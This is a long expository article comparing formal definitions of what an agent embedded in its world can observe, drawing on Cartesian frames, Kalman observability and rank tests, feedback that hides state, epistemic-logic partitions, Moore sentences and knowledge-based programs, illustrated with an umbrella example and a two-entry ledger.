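# What an Agent Inside Its World Can Observe: The Competing Formal Definitions

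## Why does "observing" become ambiguous when the observer is part of the world?

In engineering and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a robot, a thermostat or a chess program. Control theory, logic, computer science and physics all have formal definitions of what an agent observes. These definitions usually agree when the agent is outside the system it observes, as when an engineer watches a boiler through a gauge. But when the agent, its memory and its choices are part of the system being described, the agent can observe a fact under one definition and not under another, and in some cases this difference changes what the agent ought to do.

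### Rain, sun and an umbrella

A small example can introduce the vocabulary. It is either rainy or sunny, and an agent either carries an umbrella or does not. Scott Garrabrant used this example in his lecture slides *Cartesian Frames* (2020) to explain one of the definitions, and it works for the others too.

A possible world is one complete way things could go, including what the agent does. Here there are four: umbrella and rain (*ur*), umbrella and sun (*us*), no umbrella and rain (*nr*), and no umbrella and sun (*ns*). An event is any set of possible worlds. "It rains" is the event {*ur*, *nr*}, "the agent carries an umbrella" is {*ur*, *us*}, and "the agent carries an umbrella exactly when it rains" is {*ur*, *ns*}.

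A partition divides the possible worlds into cells, with each world in exactly one cell. It represents a question, and each cell is one answer. For example, "What is the weather?" is the partition with cells {*ur*, *nr*} and {*us*, *ns*}. Partitions range from a single cell containing every world, which settles nothing, to the finest partition, which gives each world its own cell and so settles every question about this small world.

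A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does for each thing it may observe. An agent with no information about the weather has two policies, to carry the umbrella or to leave it. An agent that learns the weather first has four, because it picks one of two acts for each of two kinds of weather:

| Policy | World if it rains | World if it is sunny |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | *ur* | *us* |
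| Never carry | *nr* | *ns* |
| Carry only in rain | *ur* | *ns* |
| Carry only in sun | *nr* | *us* |

The bottom two rows are conditional policies: the agent acts one way if an event holds and another way if it does not.

Possible worlds can also describe what somebody knows. The fewer worlds a person considers possible, the more that person knows. *A Model for Knowledge*, a chapter of the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, gives the example of a man walking through San Francisco on a sunny day with no news of London. It is sunny in San Francisco in every world he considers possible, so he knows that it is sunny there. It is raining in London in only some of those worlds, so he does not know whether it is raining there. If a reliable source tells him that London is sunny, he rules out the worlds in which it is raining there.

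### Five things the word can mean

Suppose someone says that the agent observes that it rains. The sentence can mean at least five things:

1. Rain and sun leave different traces on the agent. Its sleeve gets wet in one case and stays dry in the other.
2. The agent's internal state rules out sun. It rains in every possible world that fits the agent's memory and current readings.
3. The agent can make its choice depend on rain, so that the conditional policies in the table are open to it.
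4. The agent's choice does not affect whether it rains. The agent finds the rain and does not make it.
5. The agent can answer correctly when someone asks whether it rains.

Short names will help: trace, knowledge, conditioning, non-influence and answering.

These ideas differ even when the observer is outside the world. A wet sleeve is a trace of rain, but on a street with lawn sprinklers it does not rule out sun, so the trace is not enough to know the weather. In a more extreme example from *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the physicist David Wolpert imagines a tree that falls in a forest and a scientist who has a video of the fall, encrypted in a way the scientist cannot undo. The video is a detailed trace of the fall, but the scientist cannot tell from watching it whether a tree fell, so for Wolpert the scientist has not observed the fall.

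Non-influence stands out on the list because it is plainly too weak on its own. A prisoner in a windowless cell has no effect on the weather but doesn't observe it either. Non-influence is included because ordinary speech contrasts observing with making. Someone who has just opened a window would hardly say they observed that it was open, though a visitor might. The formal definition based on this idea adds a further condition to exclude cases like the prisoner's.

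### A player at a screen

The differences hardly matter for one kind of observer. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a video game player called Alexei, who sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. Suppose the game is the umbrella world. The program picks the weather, shows a grey picture for rain or a blue one for sun, then waits for Alexei to press "umbrella" or "no umbrella".

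Alexei observes the weather in all five senses. Rain and sun light up different pixels, so the weather leaves a trace. He knows how the game works, and the screen is grey only in rain, so a grey screen rules out sun. He can decide in advance which button to press for grey and which for blue, so all four policies are available to him. If a friend in the next room asks about the weather in the game, he can look at the screen and answer correctly. The program picked the weather before it read the controller, so his choice can't affect it.

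Two separate features of the game bring this about. Alexei has trace, knowledge, conditioning and answering together because the pictures match the weather one to one. If the screen breaks and always shows grey, he loses all four. Non-influence comes from the order in which the program runs, so a broken screen doesn't affect it. The example also makes the modest assumptions that Alexei remembers what he saw a second ago and that his thumb moves as he intends. In a longer game, his earlier presses affect later pictures, but the picture on the screen is already fixed when he chooses.

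Much of the theory of rational agents assumes an arrangement like Alexei's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) says that single-agent reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, typically assumes a clean separation of agent and environment, with well-defined channels for actions and observations. The best-known idealised agent of this kind is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model that considers every computable environment it might be in. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's division of mind from matter, because AIXI acts on its environment from outside and nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy.

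### An agent inside the world

People and robots are in the position of Emmy, whom Demski and Garrabrant contrast with Alexei. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is part of the environment she models and acts on, with no fixed boundary between her and the rest of it. According to Demski and Garrabrant, such agents lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as everything else. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels and look for the best input, but Emmy has no such function because what she chooses is "just another fact about the environment".

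This unsettles the word "observe" at three points: Emmy's choice, her record of the world, and the modeller's description of her and her surroundings.

Emmy's choice is now part of the world, and it may influence what she sees. For example, suppose someone asks a sleeping person "Are you asleep?" and the question wakes them. If they answer "no", that answer is a trace, because the asker now knows they are awake and could tell a third party. But non-influence fails, because the question woke them. Conditioning also fails, because the asker had no way to speak only if the other person was already awake.

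The same split appears in the umbrella world if it rains exactly when the agent leaves its umbrella at home, so that only *us* and *nr* are possible. An agent that remembers leaving the umbrella behind knows that it rains without looking at the sky, because *nr* is the only world that fits its memory. But it cannot use this knowledge to follow the policy "carry only in rain", because that policy leads to *ur* in rain and *ns* in sun, and neither world is possible.

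Alexei can keep notes on the game without changing it, but Emmy's record of the world is part of that world and can change what it describes. For example, a traffic report correctly shows at noon that the coast road is empty, a few thousand drivers read it, and by half past twelve the road is full because of the report. Demski and Garrabrant have a harsher version, in which someone is mapping a road still under construction and the builders will look at the map and build so as to prove it wrong. No map of the final route can then be correct, however well the mapmaker can see.

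A record inside the world is also just a physical state, which has no meaning on its own. *The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) studies observers that are systems of classical particles, each with a record that is part of its own state. According to the paper, the record alone does not determine what the observer knows. To infer a fact about the object from the record, the observer must also know which physical interaction took place and what states the measuring system might have started in. *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* makes the corresponding point about computer processes. What a process knows depends on which other situations are possible, so its internal state alone is generally not enough to tell what it knows. Similarly, a wet sleeve proves that it rained only if nothing else, such as a sprinkler, could have wet it.

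Making the record can also put it out of date. In one interaction that Gonda and colleagues analyse, the object and the system that will carry the record swap states. If the observer's whole state counts as its record, the observer ends up with perfect information about the object's earlier state. But the object retains no sign of that state, and a second observer who repeated the measurement would get an unrelated result. Similarly, if an agent tests a match by striking it and it lights, the test uses the match up, so "the agent observes that the match is good" is true of the past and false of the present. Alexei never has to draw this distinction because his looking does not change the game.

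Finally, somebody has to decide where Emmy ends and how finely to describe the world around her. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) discuss Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick. The stick may count as part of the observer or as another object, depending on what the person is doing. They add that moving the boundary can change important quantities, such as which policy is best.

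Suppose the agent in the umbrella world has a phone in its pocket that has just received a rain warning. If the phone is part of the agent, the agent's internal state rules out sun, so the agent knows that it is raining. If the phone is part of the environment, the agent doesn't know this until it looks. The physical situation is the same in both cases. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) states logicians' rule of thumb for such cases, that an agent's local state, the part of the world's state that lies inside the agent, should hold the information the agent may use when it decides what to do. The rule is sensible, but it implicitly makes the definition of knowledge depend on what the agent can condition its actions on. Someone must specify that before the model can be used to determine what the agent knows.

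The description level, meaning how finely the set of possible worlds separates situations, is a choice of the same sort. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a paper on the same framework as the slides, gives the example of a model with only one world in which a woman called Amy has a sandwich for lunch. Such a model cannot separate the case where she also has red socks from the case where she has yellow ones. Similarly, splitting the rain in the umbrella world into drizzle and downpour makes six worlds instead of four. An agent that can feel only wet or dry could fully answer "What is the weather?" before the split but cannot afterwards, although its senses have not changed. Emmy cannot avoid the issue by using the finest possible description, because she is smaller than her environment and any model that fits in her head leaves something out.

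### Where each field begins

The formal traditions start from different items on the list.

Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems using measurements, starts from the readings a system produces. Two states are distinguishable if they can lead to different readings. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, starts from the worlds that an agent's internal state rules out.

Partially observable decision processes, the standard model of a robot with imperfect sensors, combine a trace with conditioning. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) uses a version in which the underlying state is hidden, sensors register an observation (the trace), and a policy turns that observation into an action (the conditioning). Hans Witsenhausen's intrinsic model, a 1970s framework for systems with many decision makers, starts from conditioning and lists the events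 that each decision may depend on.

Cartesian frames also start from conditioning, but they derive it from a table of the agent's options. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant treats an input as the answer to "What can I condition my choices on?" rather than as the result of going to look at something. Under this definition, an agent with a single option observes everything. His later theory of finite factored sets, in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), builds on non-influence. An agent observes an event if its choice cannot affect the event and, in the worlds where the event fails, makes no difference to anything the agent cares about. The agent can then safely assume that the event holds.

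Wolpert defines observation in terms of answering questions. An observer must be able to correctly answer every question of the form "Does this quantity have that value?", and both the question and the answer are facts about the universe being observed.

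## How does control theory decide whether a state can be observed?

Engineers often need to know something about a machine that its instruments don't measure. A drone may have a sensor for its height but none for its vertical speed, which engineers can calculate from two height readings taken a moment apart. Control theory calls a system observable if its whole state can be worked out from its readings over time. Rudolf Kalman introduced this idea and a test for it in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960).

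The state of a system is the shortest list of numbers that fixes its future behaviour, given whatever anyone does to it from then on. For a pendulum, the position and the velocity are enough. Engineers write the state as x, the input (what someone does to the system) as u, and the output (what the instruments read) as y. A linear system obeys

x' = Ax + Bu, y = Cx

where A, B and C are fixed tables of numbers, or matrices. A describes how the state develops on its own, B how the input changes it, and C which combinations of the state the instruments read. In discrete time x' means the state one step later, and in continuous time it means the state's rate of change.

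The system is observable if no two initial states give the same outputs under the same inputs. The observer knows the three matrices and sees the inputs and outputs.

### The rank test

Suppose time runs in steps and the state has n numbers in it. The first three readings are

y(0) = Cx(0)
y(1) = CAx(0) + CBu(0)
y(2) = CA²x(0) + CABu(0) + CBu(1)

The observer knows the inputs, so it can subtract every term that contains u. This leaves Cx(0), CAx(0), CA²x(0) and so on, which give linear equations for the n unknown numbers in x(0). Stacking C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ gives the observability matrix. The equations have a single solution exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are linearly independent. If the rank is lower, the matrix sends some nonzero vector v to zero, and the initial states x(0) and x(0) + v produce identical readings.

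The stack can stop at CAⁿ⁻¹ because, by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, Aⁿ is a weighted sum of lower powers of A. The rows of CAⁿ therefore add no information, and an observer who has learned nothing about v after n readings never will. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese derive the same test for continuous time in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, using successive derivatives of the output instead of successive readings. In continuous time, the observer can use an interval of any length, however short.

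One of their examples is an oscillator whose position is sampled at regular intervals, such as a pendulum photographed every τ seconds. If the pendulum swings at angular frequency ω, the observability matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (cos ωτ, sin ωτ / ω). These are independent unless sin ωτ is zero, which happens when τ is a whole number of half-periods. So one picture a second isn't enough to determine the velocity of a pendulum with a two-second period. If the first picture shows it at the bottom of its swing, so does every later one, and the pictures look just like those of a pendulum hanging still.

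Even then, the camera records the position. Westphal (1995), in *Observability*, warns that a system that fails the test is not thereby "unobservable", because some facts about its state may still be available. Kalman's original definition concerned such facts. He called a linear function of the state observable if measurements over a finite time determine its initial value, and he called the system completely observable if this holds for every such function. The rank test can be adapted to a single quantity Lx. As Darouach (2026) shows in *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability*, the readings determine Lx exactly when adding the row L to the observability matrix leaves its rank unchanged. This version is closer to ordinary speech, in which people usually talk about observing particular things, such as the temperature or the weather, rather than a complete state.

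All these tests give a yes or no answer. Engineers also have graded measures of observability, which *Structural, Dynamical and Symbolic Observability* (Aguirre, Portes and Letellier, 2018) reviews.

### The state then and the state now

Observability is about the initial state, but somebody steering a machine usually wants the current one. An observer who has worked out the initial state and knows the inputs can calculate the current state, so observability is enough for both. An observer who can work out the current state may not be able to recover the initial one, because in some systems different initial states lead to the same later state under the same inputs.

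Take a ledger that keeps only its last two entries. Let x₂ be the latest entry and x₁ the one before it. At each step a clerk makes a new entry u, the latest entry moves back one place and the oldest drops out:

x₁' = x₂, x₂' = u

Suppose the ledger has no display. After two steps, an observer who knows what the clerk entered still knows what the ledger holds, because it holds the clerk's last two entries. But nobody can recover the two entries that were there at the start.

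Dahleh and colleagues give the general condition. The observer can recover the current state after n steps if every difference between initial states that does not show in the outputs has vanished by then. When the matrix A is invertible, differences never vanish, so the observer can recover the current state if and only if it can recover the initial one. The same is true in continuous time. In lectures he gave in 1968, Kalman called the recovery of the current state "constructibility", and added in a footnote that the older literature, beginning with his own work of 1960, had called it "observability". The example of the struck match depended on the same difference between past and present.

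### When the choice of input matters

An observer of a linear system can learn as much about its initial state by leaving the system alone as by experimenting on it. Kalman (1963) wrote that observability "depends only on the outputs but not on the inputs." If two initial states a and b receive the same inputs u, the terms containing u are identical and cancel, so the outputs at step k differ by CAᵏ(a − b), which doesn't depend on u.

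Nonlinear systems can behave differently. Glad (2014), in *Dynamic Systems 2014, Lecture 2*, gives a small example in continuous time:

x₁' = x₂u, x₂' = x₁x₂, y = x₁

Whether the observer can determine x₂ depends on the input u. If u is zero, x₁ never changes, so the output is constant whatever the value of x₂. If u is 1, the output changes at the rate x₂, so the observer can read x₂ off the slope.

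The definition must therefore specify which inputs count. Hermann and Krener (1977), in *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability*, call two states indistinguishable only if they give the same outputs under every input. Glad's system is observable under this definition because some input reveals x₂, even though an observer who never tries such an input learns nothing about x₂.

A single well-chosen input can often distinguish every pair of states that some input can distinguish. *Exponential stabilizability and observability at the target imply semiglobal exponential stabilizability* (2024) cites a theorem by Héctor Sussmann that such a "universal" input exists for every analytic system, meaning one whose equations can be expanded as power series.

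This guarantee does not hold for machines with finitely many states. *Undecidability everywhere?* describes a machine with three states and three inputs, which can be pictured as buttons. Pressing button 1 lights a lamp only if the machine is in state 1, and then puts the machine in state 1 whatever state it was in before. Buttons 2 and 3 do the same for states 2 and 3. For any two states, some button lights the lamp in one but not the other, so the machine is observable by Hermann and Krener's definition. But someone who presses button 1 and sees no light learns only that the machine was in state 2 or state 3, and because the machine is now in state 1 either way, no further press can show which.

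The problem goes away with many identical machines, since one can press a different button on each. *Computational universes* credits the distinction between having one machine and having unlimited copies to the automata theorist Edward Moore. An agent inside the world it studies has only one copy, and what it sees may depend on what it does. So even if some experiment could separate each pair of states, the agent may be unable to find out which state its world is in.

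### The controller inside the system

So far the inputs have come from outside. Now give the ledger a display that shows the sum of its two entries, and let the clerk follow a fixed rule:

x₁' = x₂, x₂' = u, y = x₁ + x₂

Without the rule, the system passes the rank test because the rows C = (1, 1) and CA = (0, 1) are independent. An auditor who sees the display and the clerk's entries can work out both original entries. The second reading is y(1) = x₂(0) + u(0), so x₂(0) = y(1) − u(0), and subtracting x₂(0) from y(0) gives x₁(0).

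The rule is that the clerk always reverses the latest entry, so that u = −x₂. Here are the first steps from two different starts:

| Step | State from (1, 0) | Input | Output | State from (0, 1) | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

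The display shows 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on in both cases. The zeros appear whatever the starting numbers, because after any step the ledger holds the previous latest entry x₂ and its reversal −x₂, which add up to zero.

An auditor who also sees the clerk's entries can tell the two starts apart. From (1, 0), the calculation gives x₂(0) = 0 − 0 = 0, and from (0, 1) it gives x₂(0) = 0 − (−1) = 1. An auditor who sees only the display can never tell them apart, even knowing the clerk's rule. With that rule included, the observability matrix has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), so its rank is 1 and only the sum of the original entries is observable. This auditor can't determine the current state either, because after the first step the ledger stays at (0, 0) if it started at (1, 0), but alternates between (1, −1) and (−1, 1) if it started at (0, 1).

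The textbook chapter *State Feedback and State Observers* notes that feedback can hide parts of the state from the output, and that several design methods rely on this. An exercise in the University of Toronto's *ECE557F Systems Control Problem Set #5* has three quantities that decay at rates 1, 2 and 3, and a gauge that reads their sum. Because the rates differ, an observer can separate the three using the gauge's record. Feedback then slows the third quantity's decay to rate 2, after which the observer cannot tell from any record of the gauge how much of the sum comes from the second quantity and how much from the third.

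Feedback can also make an unobservable system observable. Suppose the ledger displays only its latest entry, so that y = x₂. The older entry then drops out without ever affecting the display, and the system fails the rank test. But if the clerk's rule is to copy the older entry, u = x₁, the display shows x₂(0) and then x₁(0), so an auditor who knows the rule can read both original entries.

The standard definition compares two starting states under the same inputs, which makes sense when the clerk may enter anything. But once the reversing rule is part of the system, the starting states (1, 0) and (0, 1) never receive the same inputs, because a different latest entry produces a different reversal. One of the two situations being compared is therefore impossible. Anyone applying the definition to a system that contains its own controller must decide whether the controller's acts count as data.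 The ledger is observable if they do, but not if only the display counts.

One branch of control theory deals with observers who cannot see all the inputs. *Nonlinear Unknown Input Observability* (2017) defines two states as indistinguishable if, for every known input, some pair of unknown inputs makes their outputs agree. The unknown inputs may differ between the two states, as the clerk's entries do in the table. Darouach uses a stricter property called strong observability, which requires the state to be zero whenever the output stays at zero, whatever the unseen inputs. The ledger lacks this property when the clerk's entries are hidden, because the reversing rule can start from (1, −1) and keep the display at zero for ever while the ledger never empties.

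An exercise by Dahleh and colleagues gives a condition under which the outputs of an observable system reveal the initial state without knowledge of the inputs. For a two-number state with one output, the condition is CB = 0, meaning that an input takes more than one step to reach the output. In the ledger CB is 1, so each new entry affects the next reading. If the display showed only the older entry, CB would be 0, and the two original entries would appear one after the other before anything the clerk did could affect the display.

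Ordinary accounts of observability don't emphasize this because they place the observer outside the system. IEEE's *Observability* says that in an observable system, no information about the state is hidden from "an external observer" who has the inputs and outputs. Hermann and Krener describe the inputs as "externally applied". Alexei fits this description because he knows which buttons he pressed. An embedded agent may have no record of its own acts, just as people who lock the front door out of habit often can't remember a minute later whether they did.

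### Distinguishability without belief, choice or use

Kalman's definition formalises only the first of the five senses of "observe", which is whether different states produce different data.

Observability guarantees that some formula computes the state from the data. It does not require anyone to have the formula, know the matrices or believe the answer. Wolpert's scientist with the encrypted video can be in this position.

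The rank test also leaves out the agent's choices. It does not include the matrix B, which describes how the input affects the state. If B were set to zero, the agent could no longer influence the state, but the test would give the same result.

The definition also doesn't require the information to arrive in time to be used. The clerk could reverse the latest entry at step 0 only by looking directly at it, and the model doesn't include that look as an output. A second clerk who sees only the display can't follow the same rule at step 0, because the display reads 1 for both starts while the rule calls for an entry of 0 in one case and −1 in the other. This clerk can work out the original latest entry at step 1, which is too late for the first move. From then on the rule is easy to follow, because the latest entry is always one the clerk has just made.

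## How does epistemic logic turn observation into knowledge?

To work out the ledger's original latest entry at step 1, the clerk has to remember the entry just made. Control theory assumes that somebody keeps the whole record of inputs and outputs. Epistemic logic works with what the agent remembers at a given moment and the possible worlds this leaves open.

### Knowledge as a partition

Take a partition of the possible worlds in which two worlds share a cell if the agent cannot tell them apart, and write P(w) for the cell that contains the world w. The agent knows an event E at w if the whole of P(w) lies inside E. The event that the agent knows E is therefore

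K(E) = {w : P(w) ⊆ E}.

The game theorist Robert Aumann, in *Interactive epistemology I*, calls this the semantic approach to knowledge, and adds that it is the usual one in economics. In the umbrella world, the agent's cells depend on whether it has a window and on whether it has already taken or left the umbrella:

| | Before it takes or leaves the umbrella | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No window | {*ur*, *us*, *nr*, *ns*} | {*ur*, *us*}, {*nr*, *ns*} |
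| Window | {*ur*, *nr*}, {*us*, *ns*} | {*ur*}, {*us*}, {*nr*}, {*ns*} |

Suppose the actual world is *ur*. If an agent is at the window and has not yet acted, its cell is {*ur*, *nr*}. It rains in both worlds, so the agent knows that it rains. Without a window, its cell also contains *us* and *ns*, so it doesn't know that it rains.

Whatever the agent knows is true, because w belongs to P(w), so if P(w) lies inside E, then w does too. The agent also knows what it knows, because all the worlds in P(w) share the same cell, so if that cell lies inside E, the agent knows E at every one of them. K(E) is therefore made up of whole cells, and so is its complement, which means that an agent that doesn't know E knows that it doesn't. Logicians call the system with these properties S5.

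### Where the cells come from

The definition doesn't explain why anyone may take the worlds and the partition as given, a question Aumann raises in his abstract. He answers it by constructing them from sentences about what people know. In *Reasoning about Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) instead derive them from the agent's internal state.

The global state at any moment consists of every agent's local state and the state of the environment. A run is one complete history, which gives the global state at times 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a system is a set of possible runs. An "interpreted" system also specifies which basic facts hold in each global state. An agent cannot distinguish two moments, in the same run or in different ones, if its local state is the same at both. It knows a fact at a given moment if the fact holds at every moment it cannot distinguish from that one.

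The umbrella world has four runs, one for each combination of weather and the agent's choice to take or leave the umbrella. The weather is fixed at time 0, and the agent has acted by time 1. If the agent's local state includes what it sees through the window and, from time 1, what it did, the definition gives the cells in the bottom row of the table. Bricking up the window removes the view from the local state, and the definition then gives the cells in the top row.

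As with the wet sleeve, what an agent knows depends on what else could have happened, which here means the whole set of possible runs. Fagin and colleagues give the example of a sender transmitting a single bit, 0 or 1, over a line that may lose messages. The sender repeats the bit until it receives an acknowledgement, because until then there are possible runs in which every copy was lost. If the line always delivered at once, the sender would know after one transmission that the bit had arrived, although its memory might be the same as after one transmission on the unreliable line. On the unreliable line, the receiver never learns whether its acknowledgement arrived, because it hears nothing both when the sender has stopped transmitting and when the sender's messages are being lost.

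The sender need not think about any of this to have knowledge in the sense Fagin and colleagues use. They describe it as "ascribed to the agents by someone reasoning about the system", and they are willing to ascribe it even to wires.

### Seeing and remembering

Suppose an agent sees rain through the hall window at eight, then decides at nine, in a windowless cloakroom, whether to take its umbrella. If it has forgotten the rain by then, its cell contains all four worlds. An agent whose house has no windows has the same cell at nine, and neither agent knows that it is raining. A notepad would help the first agent remember what it saw, but the second needs a window to see the rain at all.

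Game theorists have the same difficulty with information sets, which group the positions in a game that a player cannot tell apart on her turn. As *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) explains, two positions may be in the same set because the player couldn't see somebody else's move, or because she has forgotten her own.

Forgetting is usually excluded by assuming perfect recall. As Fagin and colleagues define it, an agent has perfect recall if its current local state always determines the sequence of different local states it has been through. This is weaker than remembering everything that happened. Their sender has perfect recall even though it does not know how many times it sent the bit, because its local state never included a count. The model does not distinguish between a sender that forgot the count and one that never observed it.

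Perfect recall doesn't preserve every piece of knowledge either. An agent with a clock knows at time 0 that it is time 0, and an agent that hasn't yet looked outside may know that it doesn't know the weather. The first piece of knowledge disappears as time passes, and the second disappears when the agent learns the weather. An agent with perfect recall keeps its knowledge of facts that stay true once they are true.

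In *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, Battigalli and Generoso (2022) object that information sets mix the rules of a game with the abilities of its players, and they describe the two separately. The rules determine a flow of information, which is the sequence of messages a player receives and actions she takes. Her memory is a function that maps each sequence to the set of sequences she cannot rule out afterwards. This set contains only the sequence that occurred if her memory is perfect, and every reordering of it if she remembers which messages came but not their order. She cannot rule out a course of play if it would have produced one of the sequences in the set.

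One of their examples is chess. In a friendly game without a scoresheet, both players see every move but have to remember the earlier ones. In a tournament, they can consult a log of the moves throughout the game. A player with a poor memory who can consult the log may therefore have the same information sets as a player with a perfect memory who cannot. Perfect recall describes both players, so it doesn't show by itself whether a player remembers the earlier moves or looks them up.

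The separation also makes it possible to model false memories, which no partition can represent because the actual world is always in the agent's cell. Battigalli and Generoso allow for a player who rules out the sequence that actually occurred. For example, an agent that saw rain but remembers sun is certain of something false.

An embedded agent's memory may also depend on what it does. *Conditional Recall* (2025) models a player who can take an action that makes her later information sets coarser, as heavy drinking might. The action doesn't change the information she has received up to that point, but it does change what she can know afterwards.

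### Knowing one's own action

Economists who use Aumann's model often include each player's own act in the description of a world and assume that the player knows it, as in the right-hand column of the table. This assumption is reasonable once the player has acted, but it causes problems while the player is still deciding.

Suppose the actual world is *ur* and the agent, which has no window, has the cell {*ur*, *us*}. It wonders whether it would do better to leave the umbrella at home. That depends on the worlds *nr* and *ns*, which it has already ruled out. The simplest conditional in logic, the material conditional, makes "if A, then B" true whenever A is false. The agent therefore knows both "if I leave the umbrella, I will stay dry" and "if I leave the umbrella, I will get soaked". Neither gives it a reason to take the umbrella or leave it.

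Moving back to the moment before the choice doesn't always help. If the agent's policy is to carry the umbrella whatever happens, and the system contains only the runs that this policy produces, the agent carries the umbrella in every run. By the definition, it knows at time 0 that it will carry the umbrella, even if it hasn't begun to think about the choice.

The agent cannot compare its options using the partition alone. It could keep a larger set of runs that includes the acts it will not perform, or add a rule for what would happen if it acted differently. Decision theorists disagree about the right rule, most famously over Newcomb-type problems, in which somebody has predicted the agent's choice.

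### Truths that learning makes false

Suppose it is raining, the agent has no window, and a friend who is always truthful calls to say, "It is raining and you do not know it." Ignoring the umbrella, the agent's cell contains two possible worlds, rain and sun. The friend's sentence is true in the rain world, since the agent doesn't know it is raining, and false in the sun world. The agent therefore rules out sun, and its cell shrinks to the rain world. The agent now knows that it is raining, so the sentence is false.

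The friend told the truth and the agent drew the right conclusion, but the agent doesn't know what it was told and never could. To know "it is raining and I do not know it", the agent would have to know both that it is raining and that it doesn't know this. Whatever the agent knows is true, so it would both know and not know that it is raining.

In the 1940s, the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed the related oddity of a person who says that he went to the pictures last Tuesday but that he doesn't believe he did. Sentences of the form "p, and the agent does not know p" have since been called Moore sentences. Logicians call a sentence successful if it always remains true after a truthful public announcement of it, and unsuccessful otherwise. *True Lies* (2016) calls the Moore sentence "the archetypical unsuccessful update". *Characterizing Successful Formulas* (2012) gives the example of Ann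 telling Bob that there is a butterfly on his head and he doesn't know it. As *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* (2026) points out, people usually make announcements to share a truth without changing it, and only successful sentences guarantee this.

*The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Yamada 2026) calls a sentence φ unknowable if "φ is true and the agent knows φ" can never hold. So φ is unknowable exactly when it is equivalent to "φ, and the agent does not know φ", which has the form of Moore's sentence. Building on earlier results by Holliday and Icard, Yamada shows that for a single agent in S5, the unknowable sentences are also exactly those that become false after finitely many announcements whenever they start out true. With several agents, sentences can also be unknowable through mechanisms that involve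 what the agents believe about one another.

The agent in the example learns a fact about itself as well as about the weather, and learning it changes the fact. This doesn't happen with the pressure in a boiler, because the pressure is not a fact about what the engineer knows. The agent can still know that the sentence was true when the friend spoke, since "It was raining at noon, and at noon I did not know it" is a fact about the past that no later discovery alters. As with the struck match, the agent has learned how things were just before it found out.

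The same thing can happen without any speech. Imagine a lamp connected to a rain gauge and to a scanner that reads the agent's memory. The lamp is on if, one second earlier, it was raining and the agent didn't know it. When the lamp first lights up, an agent that understands the device learns that it is raining, so a second later the lamp goes out. If the agent has perfect recall, the lamp stays out. If the agent's local state holds only whether the lamp is on, then once the lamp is out the agent can't rule out sun. It no longer knows that it is raining, so the lamp comes on again and keeps blinking for as long as the rain lasts.

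### Actions that depend on knowledge

Fagin and colleagues' sender can follow the rule "keep sending the bit until you know that the receiver has it." They call such a rule a knowledge-based program. The rule works for both reliable and unreliable lines, but an engineer still has to work out when the sender will know that the receiver has the bit.

These programs are circular because the agent's actions depend on its knowledge, its knowledge depends on which runs are possible, and the possible runs depend on its actions. *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) explains that this circularity only appears vicious. One can pick a candidate policy, list the runs it produces, and work out what the agent would know if those were the only possible runs. If the program then prescribes the same actions as the candidate, the candidate implements the program. There may be one such policy,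 several, or none.

Fagin and colleagues give two short programs that show how this can go wrong. An agent controls a bit that starts at 0, and the agent's local state is the bit's current value. The agent can set the bit to 1 or do nothing.

| Program | If the agent never sets the bit | If the agent sets the bit at once |
|---|---|---|
| Set the bit to 1 if you know it will be 1 at some point | It does not know this, so it should do nothing. Consistent. | It knows this, so it should set the bit. Consistent. |
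| Set the bit to 1 if you know it will never be 1 | It knows this, so it should set the bit. Contradiction. | It does not know this, so it should do nothing. Contradiction. |

Waiting a while before setting the bit is not a third possibility. The agent's local state is 0 throughout the wait, so it knows the same things at the start as just before it acts, and should have acted at the start. Allowing both runs in the table doesn't make the second program work either. The agent would then not know that the bit stays at 0, so it should do nothing, and the run in which it sets the bit would be impossible.

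These programs refer to the future, but that isn't essential. *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)* (Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus, 2023) discusses an agent that cannot see a variable x, which starts at 0. The agent sets x to 3 if it knows that x is not 1, and sets x to 1 if it knows that x is not 3. Suppose it only ever sets x to 1. Since it cannot see x or tell the time, it can never rule out that x is already 1, so it never sets x to 3. It does know that x is not 3, so it sets x to 1. The opposite behaviour, in which it only ever sets x to 3, is consistent for the same reasons.

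A more practical example from Fagin and colleagues is a robot moving forward along a track with positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. The environment moves it one step at a time, with pauses, and the robot can only decide to halt. Its sensor may be off by one in either direction, and its local state is the current reading. It should stop somewhere in positions 2 to 4, so its program is to halt if it knows that it is there. A reading of 3 is always enough, because the robot must then be at 2, 3 or 4. Whether a reading of 4 is enough depends on the robot's policy:

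- Suppose the robot halts only when the reading is 3. It may pass position 4 with a reading of 4 or 5 and go on to position 5, where the sensor may also read 4. A reading of 4 therefore doesn't show that the robot is in the target region, so the program gives it no reason to halt.
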